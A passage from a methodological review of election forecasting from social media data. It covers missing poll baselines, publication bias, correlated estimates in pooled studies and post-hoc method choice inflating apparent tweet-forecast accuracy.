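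Few of the studies used the data needed for such a baseline. Of the 80 studies listed, 15 use opinion polls, 16 use past election results, and 27 use at least one of the two. Among the 62 that use social media, only 14 use polls or past results. The list covers only the data that went into each model, so a few other studies may have compared their forecasts with polls that weren't inputs.

Even fewer studies test a model on a later election. Eighteen of the 80 studies cover more than one election, but some of these use only polls or official results. Of the 62 with social media data, eight cover more than one election, and only six of those include the same country in different years. So at most six could have trained a model on one election and tested it on the next in that country, as Huberty did in 2012.

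Maruyama and Digiampietri found no sign that social media forecasts had caught up with polls since 2020. To describe the earlier gap, they give an average error of 2.3 points and attribute it to Skoric and colleagues' 2020 paper, but that paper's average error for vote share is 4.8 points. The 2.3 figure matches the most accurate group in the paper's conference version, nine estimates that combined the content of posts with structural features. Using it makes the typical forecast's error look about half as large as it was.

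The reviewers did not average the results because the 80 studies differ too much in country, voting system, data and measure. For example, an MAE from a two-candidate race cannot be averaged with the accuracy of a winner prediction in a ten-party election. They attribute this to the lack of a standard way to validate forecasts, a problem Brito and colleagues had raised in 2021 after reviewing work from 2008 to 2019. They propose an agreed measure for each kind of prediction, a standard set of models for comparison, and public data sets on which everyone tests.

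### Why pooling does not fix small samples

The pooled studies used dozens of methods, each usually in one election, so their average doesn't measure how well any particular method works. Pooling would be more useful if one team had fixed a method and run it in every country. Detecting a gap of 0.35 points between a tweet model and the polls might take 64 elections, and 31 countries would together hold that many sooner than the United States would hold 64 presidential elections.

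Unpublished failures also make the average error look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 teams test a method whose errors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points, so its true average error is 5. If all 30 teams with an error below 3 points publish, but only 20 of the other 70 do, the published errors average 3.5. Collecting ten times as many studies would shrink the margin of error but leave the average at 3.5, just as averaging more polls doesn't remove a bias they all share.

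Unpublished studies can't be counted, and Phillips and colleagues say this biases their own view of the field. Researchers can still check whether a striking first result holds up when repeated. Predicting vote share from tweet counts gave an error of 1.65 points in Germany, but 5.23 in Singapore and about 4.5 in India's 2014 election. O'Connor and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.73 between tweets and Obama's job approval. In 2012, Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers applied the same method to slightly different dates and got 0.22. They raised it to about 0.64 with a trained classifier, but Phillips and colleagues could not tell whether this was better than using the previous polls.

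Selective publication would produce this pattern, because lucky results get into print first and later attempts are closer to the truth. The pattern could also arise because Twitter differs between countries or changes over time, and a few repeat studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

Several estimates from the same election provide less information than the same number of independent estimates. Skoric and colleagues' pool has about six estimates per study, and those from one study share the same tweets, voters and campaign. If their correlation is 0.5, which is only a guess, the formula used earlier for correlated states implies that six of them provide as much information as 1.7 independent estimates. The 232 MAE estimates would then be equivalent to about 66 independent ones, and the standard errors would nearly double. The gap between lexicons and machine learning would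 be about 1.7 standard errors instead of three.

Some of the pooled elections are covered by more than one paper. The conference version includes Tumasjan and colleagues' study of Germany's 2009 election, the Pirate Party paper that reanalysed it, and Gayo-Avello's review, which reprints the prediction errors from both. It also includes two papers by the same team on the same six Senate races.

One study of the 2012 Republican primaries may account for much of the apparent difference between platforms in the 2020 pool of 74 studies. In the pool, forecasts from blogs missed by 1.4 points on average and forecasts from YouTube by 9.9, with each average based on three estimates. Pimenta and colleagues' study of the primaries, which is in the pool, had errors of 1.7 points for blogs and 10.4 for YouTube.

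When researchers choose their method after the election, the error they publish measures how well the method fits a known result. Averaging a hundred such errors gives a precise estimate of that fit, but the average will usually be smaller than the error of a forecast made in advance.

Unpublished failures and analysis choices made after the election result was known both tend to make tweets look more accurate than they are, so the finding that they trail polls is fairly safe. However, the 4.8-point figure is probably too pessimistic about the best current methods, because critics deliberately published failures and many of the pooled studies used crude tweet counts or word lists that a careful forecaster would no longer choose. The ranking of methods is less certain. Studies using machine learning covered different countries and years from those using word lists, and nobody knows whether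 users of one method were quicker to discard bad results.
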